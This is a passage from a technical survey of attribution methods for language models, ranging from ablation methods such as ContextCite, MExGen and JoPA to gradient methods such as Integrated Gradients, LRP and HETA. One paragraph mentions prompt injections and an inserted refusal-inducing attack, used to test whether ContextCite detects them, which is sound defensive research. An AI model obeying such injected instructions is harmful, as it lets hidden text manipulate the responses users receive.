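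Leave-one-out always finds the single token whose deletion lowers the score most, but it gives both mentions of the meeting date a score of 0. In *XPrompt*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) give a more ordinary example, the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Deleting "doctor" may have little effect because "patient" already suggests a doctor, and vice versa. They argue that leave-one-out would rank "his" highest.

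Random replacement replaces a token with a random one from the vocabulary, so later tokens keep their positions. One draw isn't very reliable, because two replacements for the same token can have quite different effects. Averaging over ten draws helps but takes $10n + 1$ runs, and most of those prompts will be unnatural. Like leave-one-out, the method changes one position at a time, so it also misses the meeting date.

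### A graph of inputs and outputs

An early method that changes several words together comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*. Models of this kind turn one sequence into another, as a translation system does. The method needs only the system's output text, and it works in four steps:

1. A variational autoencoder produces variations of the input sentence. This is a pair of networks: an encoder that turns a sentence into a distribution over lists of numbers, and a decoder that turns a list back into a sentence. Decoding lists sampled near the original gives sentences with similar meanings but some different words.
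2. The system translates every variation.
3. For each word of the original translation, a logistic regression predicts whether that word appears in the new translation from which of the original input words are still there.
4. The regression weights become links in a graph between input and output words, and an algorithm divides this graph into groups.

The regression for output word $j$ is

$$P(y_j \text{ appears}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \theta_{ij}\,\phi_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

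where $\phi_i$ is 1 if input word $i$ is still present and 0 if not. A large $\theta_{ij}$ means that output word $j$ tends to disappear when input word $i$ does. For example, suppose the variations of "The dog is black" include "The car is black". The French translation changes from "Le chien est noir" to "La voiture est noire", because "voiture" is feminine. The word "dog" can therefore get links to "Le" and "noir" as well as to "chien".

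The regression is Bayesian, so it also estimates how uncertain each weight is. The last step groups the words so that the links cut between groups have as little total weight as possible, allowing for some of the weights being wrong. Each group is a small explanation made up of a few input words and the output words that depend on them.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested the method on a pronunciation dictionary, where they knew which letters should be linked to which sounds. For variations of each word, they used other dictionary words within two letter edits of it. On 100 words they had labelled by hand, the method's error rate was only about ten percentage points higher than that of a specialised alignment system trained on the whole dictionary. For translation, they report that the explanations closely resembled the attention scores of a neural translation system. This is weaker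 evidence, because attention scores may not be faithful.

Each variation takes one run, and the user chooses how many variations to make. The main weakness is that the researcher can't choose which words change together, because that depends on the autoencoder. If "dog" usually disappears in the same variations as "black", their effects will be hard to separate by regression, just as they would be in a log of old prompts. The regression also leaves out new words, so when "car" replaces "dog", any effect of "car" counts as an effect of losing "dog".

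### Replacing a third of the prompt at random

This problem is smaller if the researcher picks the words to change at random. In *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024), the method explains one generated token at a time. It gives the prompt tokens random starting scores and then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick 30% of the prompt tokens at random.
2. Replace them with tokens suggested by RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks.
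3. Run the language model and record the fall in the generated token's probability, $\Delta p$.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens by $\ln\frac{1 + \Delta p}{1 - \Delta p}$ and lower all other scores by the same amount.

If the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.1, then $\Delta p = 0.6$ and the scores move by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Some of the replaced tokens will not have contributed to the fall. Their scores rise as much as those of the important tokens in that round, but in the next round the important tokens are replaced alongside different ones, so these unwarranted increases tend to average out.

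The method stops when it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and the generated token is still among the model's top three predictions. A softmax then makes every score positive, so the final scores cannot show that a token made the output less likely.

ReAGent can detect the meeting date because about 9% of its random choices include both mentions, but it uses many runs. Across six GPT and OPT models, it needed an average of 108 to 364 steps. Each step takes one run to measure the effect and another to check the stopping rule, and Zhao and Shan average the results of three separate attempts. At 250 steps per attempt, that comes to 1,500 runs for one generated token. Leave-one-out would have needed about 50 runs at most, because their prompts averaged 35 to 50 tokens.

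Using random tokens instead of RoBERTa's suggestions took 9 to 35 times as many steps, probably because the model's prediction rarely stays the same when most of the prompt is random words. Zhao and Shan prefer RoBERTa and say that random tokens were not consistently more faithful. But on their measure of how much the prediction changes when they damage high-scoring tokens, random tokens did better for all six models, possibly because of the extra steps.

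In a separate test on a small GPT-2 model, each prompt contained a clue, such as "Tennessee" when the answer was "Nashville", and an irrelevant sentence. ReAGent's top tokens included the clue in 93% of cases and excluded the irrelevant sentence in 71%, compared with 99% and 50% for Integrated Gradients.

### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

ContextCite makes better use of random changes by fitting one model to all the results. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, designed it for responses based on a supplied text, such as a news article. It usually attributes a statement to sentences of that text, not to tokens. For each run, it keeps or deletes every sentence with probability 1/2, and records the probability $p$ of the original statement. It then looks for weights that predict the results:

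$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\Big(\ln\frac{p_r}{1 - p_r} - b - \sum_j w_j v_{rj}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs, and $v_{rj}$ is 1 if run $r$ kept sentence $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is the sentence's attribution score. The method predicts log-odds instead of probabilities because a linear model can predict a probability below 0 or above 1. The last term penalises non-zero weights, so most sentences get a weight of exactly 0. This is called LASSO.

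The penalty lets the method use fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence text about Antarctica, because the response depended mainly on two sentences. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ is the number that matter.

A random ablation removes both mentions of the meeting date a quarter of the time, so about 8 of 32 runs will show the effect. Suppose we fit the linear model directly to the toy score, with no penalty and all four combinations equally common. Each mention gets a weight of 1/2, and the constant $b$ is 1/4:

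| Mentions kept | Actual score | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

The method detects both mentions, but the predictions are wrong in every row. The weights, like the Shapley values, would also be 1/2 if the model needed both words.

More copies make the problem worse. If ten sentences all gave the date, a random ablation would remove all ten only once in 1,024 runs on average. In 32 runs, the chance of this happening at all would be 3%, so all ten would probably get scores near 0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that the linear model may fail when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest keeping some runs out of the fit and checking how well the weights predict their results.

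ContextCite was tested on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset, using Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention and text similarity at finding sentences whose removal lowered the probability of the response. It also found prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to manipulate the model's response. The injected text had the highest score more than 95% of the time, although some test sets were small.

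Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town after researchers inserted an attack designed to cause refusals. ContextCite appeared to miss the attack because it attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester's death, but the model refused to summarise the article even without the attack.

Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John. Holding the generated prefix fixed can hide the source text's contribution, as in the apple problem. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may get no attribution to the source text.

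### The number of runs for 1,000 tokens

The differences in computation become very large for a prompt of 1,000 tokens:

| Method | Number of runs | For 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of random ablations | Chosen by the user | 32 to 256 |
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 1,001 |
| Ten random replacements per token | $10n + 1$ | 10,001 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | About $10^{301}$ |

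At a tenth of a second per run, 32 ablations would take about 3 seconds and leave-one-out under two minutes. Exact Shapley values would take more than $10^{292}$ years, so researchers have to estimate them. Adding the tokens one at a time in a random order takes 1,001 runs per order, and a good estimate needs many orders.

Another approach, Kernel SHAP, estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model with a particular weighting of the runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared it with ContextCite's unweighted fit by deleting the sentences each method ranked highest and measuring the effect. ContextCite's top-ranked sentences were more influential, especially when the methods used few runs. The test didn't measure how accurately either method estimated Shapley values.

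With only 32 runs, LASSO can give non-zero weights to at most 32 tokens, so it can't score 1,000 tokens reliably unless very few of them matter. If the prompt has 50 sentences, switching from sentences to tokens raises $\log d$ only from 3.9 to 6.9, but $k$ could rise much more, because a response that depends on two sentences may depend on dozens of their words. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used words as units, the linear model predicted the effects of new ablations less accurately. They suggest this is because more words matter for each statement and words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

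### From sentences to words

Scoring sentences first, and then scoring the parts of only the important ones, avoids much of this work. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which splits a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It scores the large units, divides only the highest-scoring ones into smaller units, and repeats the process.

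Suppose the 1,000 tokens form 50 sentences of 20 tokens each. Leave-one-out on the sentences takes 51 runs. Splitting the top three sentences into tokens adds 60 more, for a total of 111 instead of 1,001. This works only if the first round picks the right sentences. If two sentences both give the meeting date, leave-one-out scores both near 0, and MExGen never scores the words inside them.

MExGen can replace leave-one-out with either of two other scoring methods. One is C-LIME, which fits a linear model to random ablations, as ContextCite does, but removes only a few units at a time. It uses 5 to 10 runs per unit, or 250 to 500 for 50 sentences. If it always removed two sentences, it would remove any particular pair only once in 1,225 runs on average, so it would usually miss the meeting date too.

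The other is L-SHAP, which estimates a Shapley value from a unit's neighbours. If $N_s$ holds the units within a set distance of unit $s$, and $S(A)$ is the score after removing the units in $A$, the value is

$$\xi_s = \frac{1}{K + 1} \sum_{A \subseteq N_s,\; |A| \le K} \binom{|N_s|}{|A|}^{-1} \big[S(A) - S(A \cup \{s\})\big],$$

where $K$ limits how many neighbours the method removes at once. With one neighbour on each side and $K = 2$, the method takes about 200 runs for 50 sentences, since neighbouring sentences share many of the same runs. It would detect two mentions of the date in adjacent sentences, but not in sentences far apart.

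Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how much the score fell as they removed the top-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens. All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP, an existing method based on Shapley values, in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset tested, although PartitionSHAP had at least as many runs. Leave-one-out, the simplest version, did nearly as well as C-LIME and L-SHAP. For Llama 3 8B on one set of news summaries, it scored 22.1, against 22.4 for C-LIME and 22.2 for L-SHAP. The additional runs used by C-LIME and L-SHAP may have helped so little because both also stay close to the original text.

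### Searching for words that matter together

Chang and colleagues search directly for a group of words that matter together. Their method first appeared as XPrompt and is now better known as JoPA, short for joint prompt attribution. The user chooses a number $k$, and the method looks for the $k$ tokens whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the response:

$$\max_{A:\;|A| = k} \; \big[P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{\setminus A})\big].$$

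Trying every group isn't feasible for a long prompt. In 1,000 tokens there are 499,500 pairs and about 8 trillion groups of five. JoPA therefore starts from a guess and improves it:

1. Compute the gradient once, and mask the $k$ tokens with the largest gradients.
2. Pick one masked token and one unmasked token at random, favouring tokens with large gradients, and swap them.
3. Rerun the model. Keep the swap if the probability of the response falls further, and otherwise undo it.
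4. Repeat the swap and rerun a set number of times.

Each swap takes one run, so the user controls the total number of runs. In the doctor example, if the masked pair is "doctor" and "story", swapping "story" for "patient" should lower the probability sharply. The method would then keep the swap, having found a pair that leave-one-out misses.

But the search can get stuck. In the toy version of the meeting prompt, the score is flat when both mentions are present, so neither mention has a gradient. If the starting group contains neither mention, swapping in only one doesn't change the probability, so JoPA undoes the swap and can never reach the pair. A real model's score is rarely so flat, so most swaps will have some effect to guide the search.

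The answer also depends on $k$. If only two tokens matter and the user asks for five, the group will include three that have no effect, whereas Halpern's definition of an actual cause excludes them. JoPA needs the gradient, so it doesn't work with closed models unless the search starts from random tokens.

### Moving the computation to training

All these methods start from scratch for every prompt. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead train AT2, a method that predicts the effects of ablations from the model's attention weights. Each layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has many attention heads. When the model generates a token, every head assigns each earlier token a weight that controls how much information the head takes from it.

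Researchers have often averaged these weights over all heads and used the result as an attribution score. This works for some models and fails badly for others, since some heads copy relevant facts from the text while others attend to tokens with no obvious connection to the response. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head. If $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to source $s$ while the model writes the response, the score is

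$$\tau_s = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s).$$

AT2 uses the language model's attention weights without changing the model, and learns only the coefficients $\theta_{lh}$, one for each attention head. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it has 1,024 coefficients to learn. For each training example, the researchers prevent the model from attending to random sets of tokens and measure how the probability of the response changes. They then adjust the coefficients so that the sums of the predicted scores correlate with the measured effects.

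Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 forward passes. Attributing a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass. Fitting a separate linear model to each response with 32 ablations takes 32 forward passes, so AT2 saves computation after about 2,000 responses. If each linear model uses 256 ablations, AT2 saves computation after about 250 responses.

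In tests on three open models, AT2 was about as accurate as a separate linear model fitted to many ablations. It consistently beat both gradients and average attention, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. It also worked for attributing an answer to the model's written reasoning. Coefficients learned from a general dataset did about as well as those learned from the task being tested. In one comparison, the researchers used each method to select the passages most relevant to a question, then had the model answer again. AT2's selections improved the answers more than those based on 32 direct ablations.

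AT2 predicts ablation effects without measuring them, so a user who needs to be sure about one response should still run some ablations. Each language model needs its own coefficients. AT2 also adds up separate scores for each source, so, like ContextCite, it has difficulty with words that can replace one another.

### Closed models

AT2 and JoPA need access to the model's internals, which companies do not provide for closed models. Leave-one-out and ContextCite need only the probability of a chosen response, but many services don't provide that either. Without these probabilities, MExGen can compare the new response with the original and use their similarity as the score. The scores then measure changes in the generated text rather than in the probability of the original response. In one summarisation experiment by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the rankings based on text similarity correlated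 at only 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking based on log-probability.

When 88 machine-learning practitioners compared the explanations, 64% preferred those based on one of the similarity measures and 31% preferred those based on log-probability. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that these preferences are evidence about the explanations' plausibility, not their faithfulness.

A user could also ask the model which parts of the text mattered, which takes a single call. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests, these rankings were usually less faithful than MExGen's. When MExGen could use log-probabilities, removing the text that the small model Granite 3.3 ranked highest had about half the effect of removing the text that MExGen ranked highest. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 came closer and tied with leave-one-out on one of two datasets.

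Another option is to run the ablations on an open model and assume that the closed one behaves similarly. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Surrogate Fidelity* with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They had the models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleted one sentence or word at a time, and recorded the change in the log-odds of the two answers. For each pair of models, they then calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's effects that a straight-line fit to the other's can explain.

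| Quantity compared | Median $r^2$ across all pairs |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answers | 0.718 |
| Effects of deleting sentences | 0.451 |
| Effects of deleting words | 0.168 |

For sentences, the median $r^2$ between an open model and a closed one was 0.404, and the lowest was 0.031. Repeating the sentence measurements gave an $r^2$ of at least 0.913, so measurement noise doesn't explain the disagreement. A heat map of words from an open model is therefore weak evidence about a closed one.

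In the table, models appear to agree on answers but disagree on the reasons, partly because the table mixes "yes" and "no" questions. Two models that usually answer correctly will have similar log-odds simply because "yes" questions differ from "no" questions. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at "yes" questions that both models got right, the median $r^2$ was 0.214 for the log-odds and 0.559 for the effects of deleting sentences. The "no" questions showed the same reversal.

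An open model better predicts which sentence most affects a closed model when its own answer depends strongly on one sentence. In the third of questions where Qwen 2.5 14B's answer depended most on one sentence, that sentence also had the largest effect on GPT-4o 82% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and picking a sentence by the words it shared with the question gave 63%. For the other two-thirds of questions, the two models had the same top sentence 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the questions where its top sentence matched GPT-4o's.

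Average attention cannot replace these measurements. It explained less than 1% of the variation in the effects of deleting sentences, although it was very similar across the open models (median $r^2$ of 0.904). All of these results come from questions with fixed answers, where two models can be scored on the same pair of words. In open-ended writing, two models would often produce different responses, so a researcher would first have to choose one text for both to score.

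## What do gradient methods compute, and when is it a causal effect?

A gradient method uses the slope of the score at the original prompt to predict how the score would change if the model were rerun on an edited prompt. The prediction can be exact, roughly right or badly wrong, depending on how the score curves between the two prompts.

### From a slope to a swap

Suppose a researcher replaces "dog", which has embedding $e$, with "cat", which has embedding $e'$, and keeps the other words the same. A Taylor expansion writes the new score in terms of the slopes and curvature at the original prompt:

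$$S(e') = S(e) + g \cdot (e' - e) + \tfrac{1}{2}(e' - e)^{\top} H\, (e' - e) + \cdots$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at "dog", and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change. The replacement effect is $S(e') - S(e)$. A gradient method keeps only the term $g \cdot (e' - e)$, which multiplies each slope by the change in the corresponding number and sums the products.

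In the earlier example, each embedding had two numbers, and the gradient at "dog" was (0.5, −0.2). Suppose the embeddings are (2, 1) for "dog", (1, 3) for "cat" and (3, 0) for "baby".

| Change to "dog" | Change in embedding | Estimated change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with "cat" | (−1, 2) | −0.9 |
| Replace with "baby" | (1, −1) | +0.7 |
| Set the embedding to zero | (−2, −1) | −0.8 |

Every row uses the same gradient, so one backward pass gives an estimate for every replacement in the vocabulary. These estimates leave out the curvature term. If $H$ had 0.2 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, that term for "cat" would be $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 \times 1^2 + 0.1 \times 2^2) = 0.3$, and including it would change the estimate from −0.9 to −0.6.

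### One number per token

Ferrando and colleagues describe two common ways to reduce a token's slopes to a single number. One is gradient times input, the dot product $g \cdot e$, which is 0.8 for "dog". This is the last row of the table with the sign reversed, so it estimates how far the score would fall if a vector of zeros replaced "dog". It doesn't estimate the effect of using another word, such as "baby", which in the example raises the estimated score instead of lowering it.

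The gradient norm is the length of $g$, here $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.54$. Among all changes to the embedding of length at most $\varepsilon$, the one that raises the score most points in the same direction as the gradient, and to first order

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\, \|g\|.$$

A change of length 0.01 can therefore raise the score by at most about 0.0054. The norm measures sensitivity in the direction where the score changes fastest, and there may be no word in that direction. It is also never negative, so it can't distinguish a word that supports the output from one that opposes it.

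Some papers use the name "gradient times input" for a different number. *Jacobian Scopes* multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding, as usual, but then takes the length of the resulting vector instead of the sum of its entries. Only the sum estimates the effect of zeroing the embedding. For "dog", the products are 1.0 and −0.2, so the sum is 0.8 and the length is 1.02.

### When the estimate is exact

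If the score is linear in the embeddings, so that $S = b + \sum_i w_i \cdot x_i$, the gradient at token $i$ is $w_i$ for every input. The estimate is exact for any replacement, however large, and the effects of several replacements add up.

For a single swap, a weaker condition is enough. The score only has to be linear in that one embedding on the line from $e$ to $e'$. The toy score $S_{\text{both}} = x_1 x_2$ meets this condition although it is not linear overall. At (1, 1) the slope for each word is the value of the other word, so gradient times input gives 1 to each. This is exactly how far the score falls when either word is removed. But the two values add up to 2, and removing both words lowers the score by only 1. The difference comes from a term in the expansion that involves both words:

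$$S(0,0) - S(1,1) = (1)(-1) + (1)(-1) + (-1)(-1) = -1.$$

The first two products are the gradient estimates. The third is the interaction, which exists because each word's slope depends on the other word.

The other toy score, $S_{\text{either}} = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, is flat around (1, 1), so both slopes are 0, and so is gradient times input. As in the first example, gradient times input matches the effect of removing one word (leave-one-out) but not the effect of removing both, which lowers the score by 1.

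Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, write down the size of the error for a smooth score. If $\Delta$ is the total change to the embeddings, then

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\Delta^{\top} H(\xi)\, \Delta\big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|H(\xi)\|\,\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\xi$ is some point between the two inputs and $\|H(\xi)\|$ is the greatest curvature there in any direction. With the same limit on curvature, a change twice as long can have an error four times as large. A researcher can make a small perturbation as small as necessary, but the distance from "dog" to "cat" is fixed by the embedding table.

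### Saturation

Gradients can also miss the effect of a single word. Suppose a prompt has one relevant word and its score is $S = \min(1, 2x)$, where $x = 1$ with the word present and $x = 0$ with it removed. Removing the word lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the slope at $x = 1$ is 0 because the score saturates (stops rising) at $x = 0.5$.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found saturation throughout an image classifier. The network identified a reflex camera in one picture with a confidence of 0.994, yet most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the confidence slightly, to 0.997. When the researchers brightened thirty images from black to normal, the score for most images levelled off by a fifth of normal brightness. The values before the softmax and the activations in intermediate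 layers also levelled off. The researchers suspect that the gradients of important features become small only after the network has learned those features well.

In a language model, the choice of score can create saturation. Suppose only "barking" and "crying" are possible, the logit for "barking" is higher by 7, and gradually removing "dog" reduces this difference linearly to −1. Gradient times input then gives the exact change in the difference. For the log-probability of "barking", it predicts a fall of 0.007, but the actual fall is 1.31. The model already gives "barking" a probability of 99.9%, so a small change in the logits barely changes the log-probability. Using the difference in logits as a contrastive score avoids this problem, although the network's layers may still saturate.

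### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to collect slopes all the way from a baseline to the input, including the part where the score is still rising. Let $\bar{x}$ be the baseline, such as all-zero embeddings, and let

$$x(\alpha) = \bar{x} + \alpha\,(x - \bar{x})$$

be the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the input. By the chain rule, the score changes along this path at the rate

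$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, S(x(\alpha)) = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \cdot \nabla_{x_i} S(x(\alpha)).$$

Integrating both sides from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$S(x) - S(\bar{x}) = \sum_i \underbrace{(x_i - \bar{x}_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} S(x(\alpha))\, d\alpha}_{\text{IG}_i}.$$

Each term in the sum is one token's Integrated Gradients score, so completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, the method replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass.

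For $S_{\text{both}}$, the slope for each word at $x(\alpha) = (\alpha, \alpha)$ is $\alpha$, which averages 1/2. For $S_{\text{either}}$, the slope is 1 until $\alpha = 1/2$ and 0 afterwards, so it also averages 1/2.

| Score at (1, 1) | Gradient times input, each word | Integrated Gradients, each word | Change in score from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_{\text{either}}$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $S_{\text{both}}$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

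Integrated Gradients gives the right total in both cases. It also gives both scores the same attributions, as Shapley values do, so it can't show whether one word would have been enough.

Integrated Gradients attributions sum to the causal effect of changing every embedding from its baseline value to its real one. A single token's attribution is the causal effect of that token only in special cases. One such case is a score without interactions, $S = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, where each attribution equals the effect of changing that token alone from its baseline to its real value. This holds even if the individual functions saturate or curve. For example, as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $\min(1, 2x)$ has slope 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 1, which is exactly the token's effect. When tokens interact, the method has to divide their joint effect between them.

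That division depends on inputs that are not text. A third score, $x_1^2 x_2$, equals $x_1 x_2$ for all four possible prompts, because each word is either absent (0) or present (1) and squaring changes neither value. Removing words therefore cannot distinguish the two scores, and each word's Shapley value is still 1/2. But the slopes along the path are now $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$, so Integrated Gradients gives the first word 2/3 and the second 1/3.

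The connection with Shapley values explains this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients corresponds to Aumann–Shapley, an economic method for sharing a project's cost. This is like cutting each word into a huge number of tiny pieces and adding all the pieces in random order. The words then grow at nearly the same rate, so the input stays close to the straight path. An ordinary Shapley value is computed by adding whole words, so the input is always a real combination of them.

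### The path from zero in a language model

Integrated Gradients takes gradients along a path where all the prompt's embeddings are scaled down together, for example to a tenth of their length, and these scaled embeddings don't correspond to any text. *Jacobian Scopes* examines this path in the small model LLaMA-3.2 1B, using a prompt for which the model predicts that a person is "liberal". The gradient norm at the real prompt was highest for "Columbia", while Integrated Gradients gave more weight to tokens near the start.

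To find out why, the researchers plotted the gradients at several points on the path. Near $\alpha = 0.01$, the gradients were so large that they dominated the average, and they fell almost entirely on the earliest tokens. The researchers attribute this to attention sinks, which are early positions that receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

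This is good evidence that the zero baseline affects the result, but it doesn't prove that the result is wrong. Integrated Gradients divides the whole difference between the model's output on the prompt and its output on a row of zeros among the tokens, and early tokens may contribute to that difference. The view that "Columbia" should rank first relies partly on what seems plausible to a reader. Still, few people who ask why a model wrote "liberal" want a comparison with its output on zeros.

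### Jumps along the path

Completeness also requires the score to change continuously, which it doesn't in some language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest router scores. As the embeddings move along the path, the router can switch to a different expert, which makes the output jump.

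Adding up gradients along a path misses any jump in the score, no matter how many points are used. For example, if the score rises steadily by 1 along the path and also jumps by 0.5 when a mixture-of-experts router switches experts, the total change is 1.5, but the gradients account for only 1.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* measures this problem in OLMoE on 60 questions. The completeness error is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in the score, as a percentage of that change. Nguyen either recomputed the router's selection of experts at every point on the path or fixed it to the experts selected for the real input. In the fixed version, the weights given to those experts could still vary.

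| Points on the path | Median error, routing recomputed | Median error, routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With recomputed routing, the error was 56% at 20 points, so it more than doubled before falling. Freezing the routing reduced the error for all 60 questions at 50 points and for 57 of them at 200. The same code had an error below 0.001% on a linear model, so a programming mistake is an unlikely explanation. Smaller trials on two other mixture-of-experts models showed a similar pattern.

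Freezing the routing also changes which effect the attributions measure. In mediation analysis terms, the choice of experts is a mediator, and holding it fixed leaves only the direct effect of the embeddings. A word that affects the output mainly by sending tokens to different experts could get a low score even if removing it would change the output a lot. With frozen routing, the attributions come closer to summing to the change in output, but this is the change under fixed routing, not the full change.

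### Relevance propagation

Another way to deal with saturation is to change the backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the predicted token's logit and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains its main principle, conservation, which means that the contributions in every layer add up to the logit. Each type of layer has its own rule for dividing contributions. Early versions for transformers applied such rules only inside the attention blocks, not to the feedforward blocks.

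*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a form of AttnLRP, a version for transformers that Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024. It computes gradient times input, but with altered slopes at the activation functions, attention and normalization layers:

$$R = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x S,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\widetilde{\nabla}$ is the altered gradient. Like an ordinary gradient, it needs only one backward pass.

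For an activation function that turns $z$ into $a(z)$, the identity rule gives the unit's input the same credit as its output. This replaces the slope $a'(z)$ in the formula above with the ratio $a(z)/z$. For $S_{\text{either}}$, if the unit computes $\min(1, z)$ with $z = x_1 + x_2 = 2$, the true slope is 0 but the ratio is 1/2. Each word therefore gets 1/2, and the credits add up to the correct total of 1.

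Products need a different rule that divides the credit between the factors, for example by giving half to each. Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. Ordinary slopes would give each factor the full credit and count it twice, as with $S_{\text{both}}$, which would violate conservation.

These relevance scores depend on how the network performs a calculation, an objection Sundararajan and colleagues raised to relevance propagation in 2016. The two-unit network from earlier, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, gives the same score as $S_{\text{either}}$ everywhere between the baseline and the input. At (1, 1), the first unit gives each word a credit of 1 and the second gives each word −1, so both words end up with 0 and the constant −1 inside the second unit gets all the credit. Every intervention on the two words has the same effect in both networks,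 so those effects alone can't determine relevance scores that differ between the networks. The relevance scores may still predict the effects well in a particular model, but only a comparison with measured effects can show whether they do.

### Adding curvature

Since a gradient leaves out curvature, Pramanik and colleagues add a measure of it. HETA scores each earlier token's contribution to the next token as

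$$\text{HETA}_i = M_i\,(\beta\, C_i + \gamma\, K_i).$$

The factor $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that reaches the final position through all the layers, weighted by the size of the information it carries. $C_i$ measures curvature by adding up absolute values from the Hessian of the log-probability. The full Hessian is too large to store, so the method multiplies it by random vectors and uses the results to estimate $C_i$. $K_i$ comes from masking the token and rerunning the model. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original probabilities $p$ and its new ones $q$:

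$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

This is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In the experiments, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5.

HETA is partly causal because its KL term measures how ablating each token actually changes the whole distribution. Like leave-one-out, this requires one ablation per token.

The case for the Hessian term is weaker. Pramanik and colleagues motivate it with flat regions, where the gradient is close to 0 but a larger change would matter. One of their examples is the smooth activation function $\log(1 + e^z)$. At $z = -5$, its slope is 0.0067 and its curvature is 0.0066. Moving to $z = 1$ raises the output by 1.31, but the slope alone predicts a rise of 0.04, and the slope and curvature together predict 0.16. The exact formula for the slope's error uses the curvature at some point between the two inputs,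 whereas HETA uses the curvature at the original input, which may also be close to 0. For $S_{\text{either}}$ at (1, 1), both slopes and all second derivatives are 0. Masking either word alone also has no effect, so HETA would miss both words.

The paper also defines the curvature term in two ways. The definition in its theoretical appendix includes the Hessian entries that link a token to other tokens, so it can detect that two words interact, and it would give each word in $S_{\text{both}}$ a curvature of 1. The estimator in the main text uses only the entries that link a token to itself, so it misses the interaction and gives 0. Neither version estimates an effect in the units of the score, because both discard the signs and ignore how far the embedding would move.

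To save computation, Pramanik and colleagues use an approximate HETA that keeps only the $k$ largest components of the Hessian and looks only at a window of text. They prove a bound on the resulting error:

$$\big|\text{HETA}_i - \widetilde{\text{HETA}}_i\big| \;\le\; \epsilon_W\,(\beta C_i + \gamma K_i) + \beta \sqrt{d}\;\tau_k + \frac{\gamma}{\mu}\,(\varepsilon_{\text{orig}} + \varepsilon_{\text{mask}}).$$

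The first term covers attention paths that leave the window. The second contains $\tau_k$, the size of the discarded part of the Hessian. The third covers changes in the model's original and masked predictions when its input is limited to the window, and $\mu$ is a lower bound on the probability of every token.

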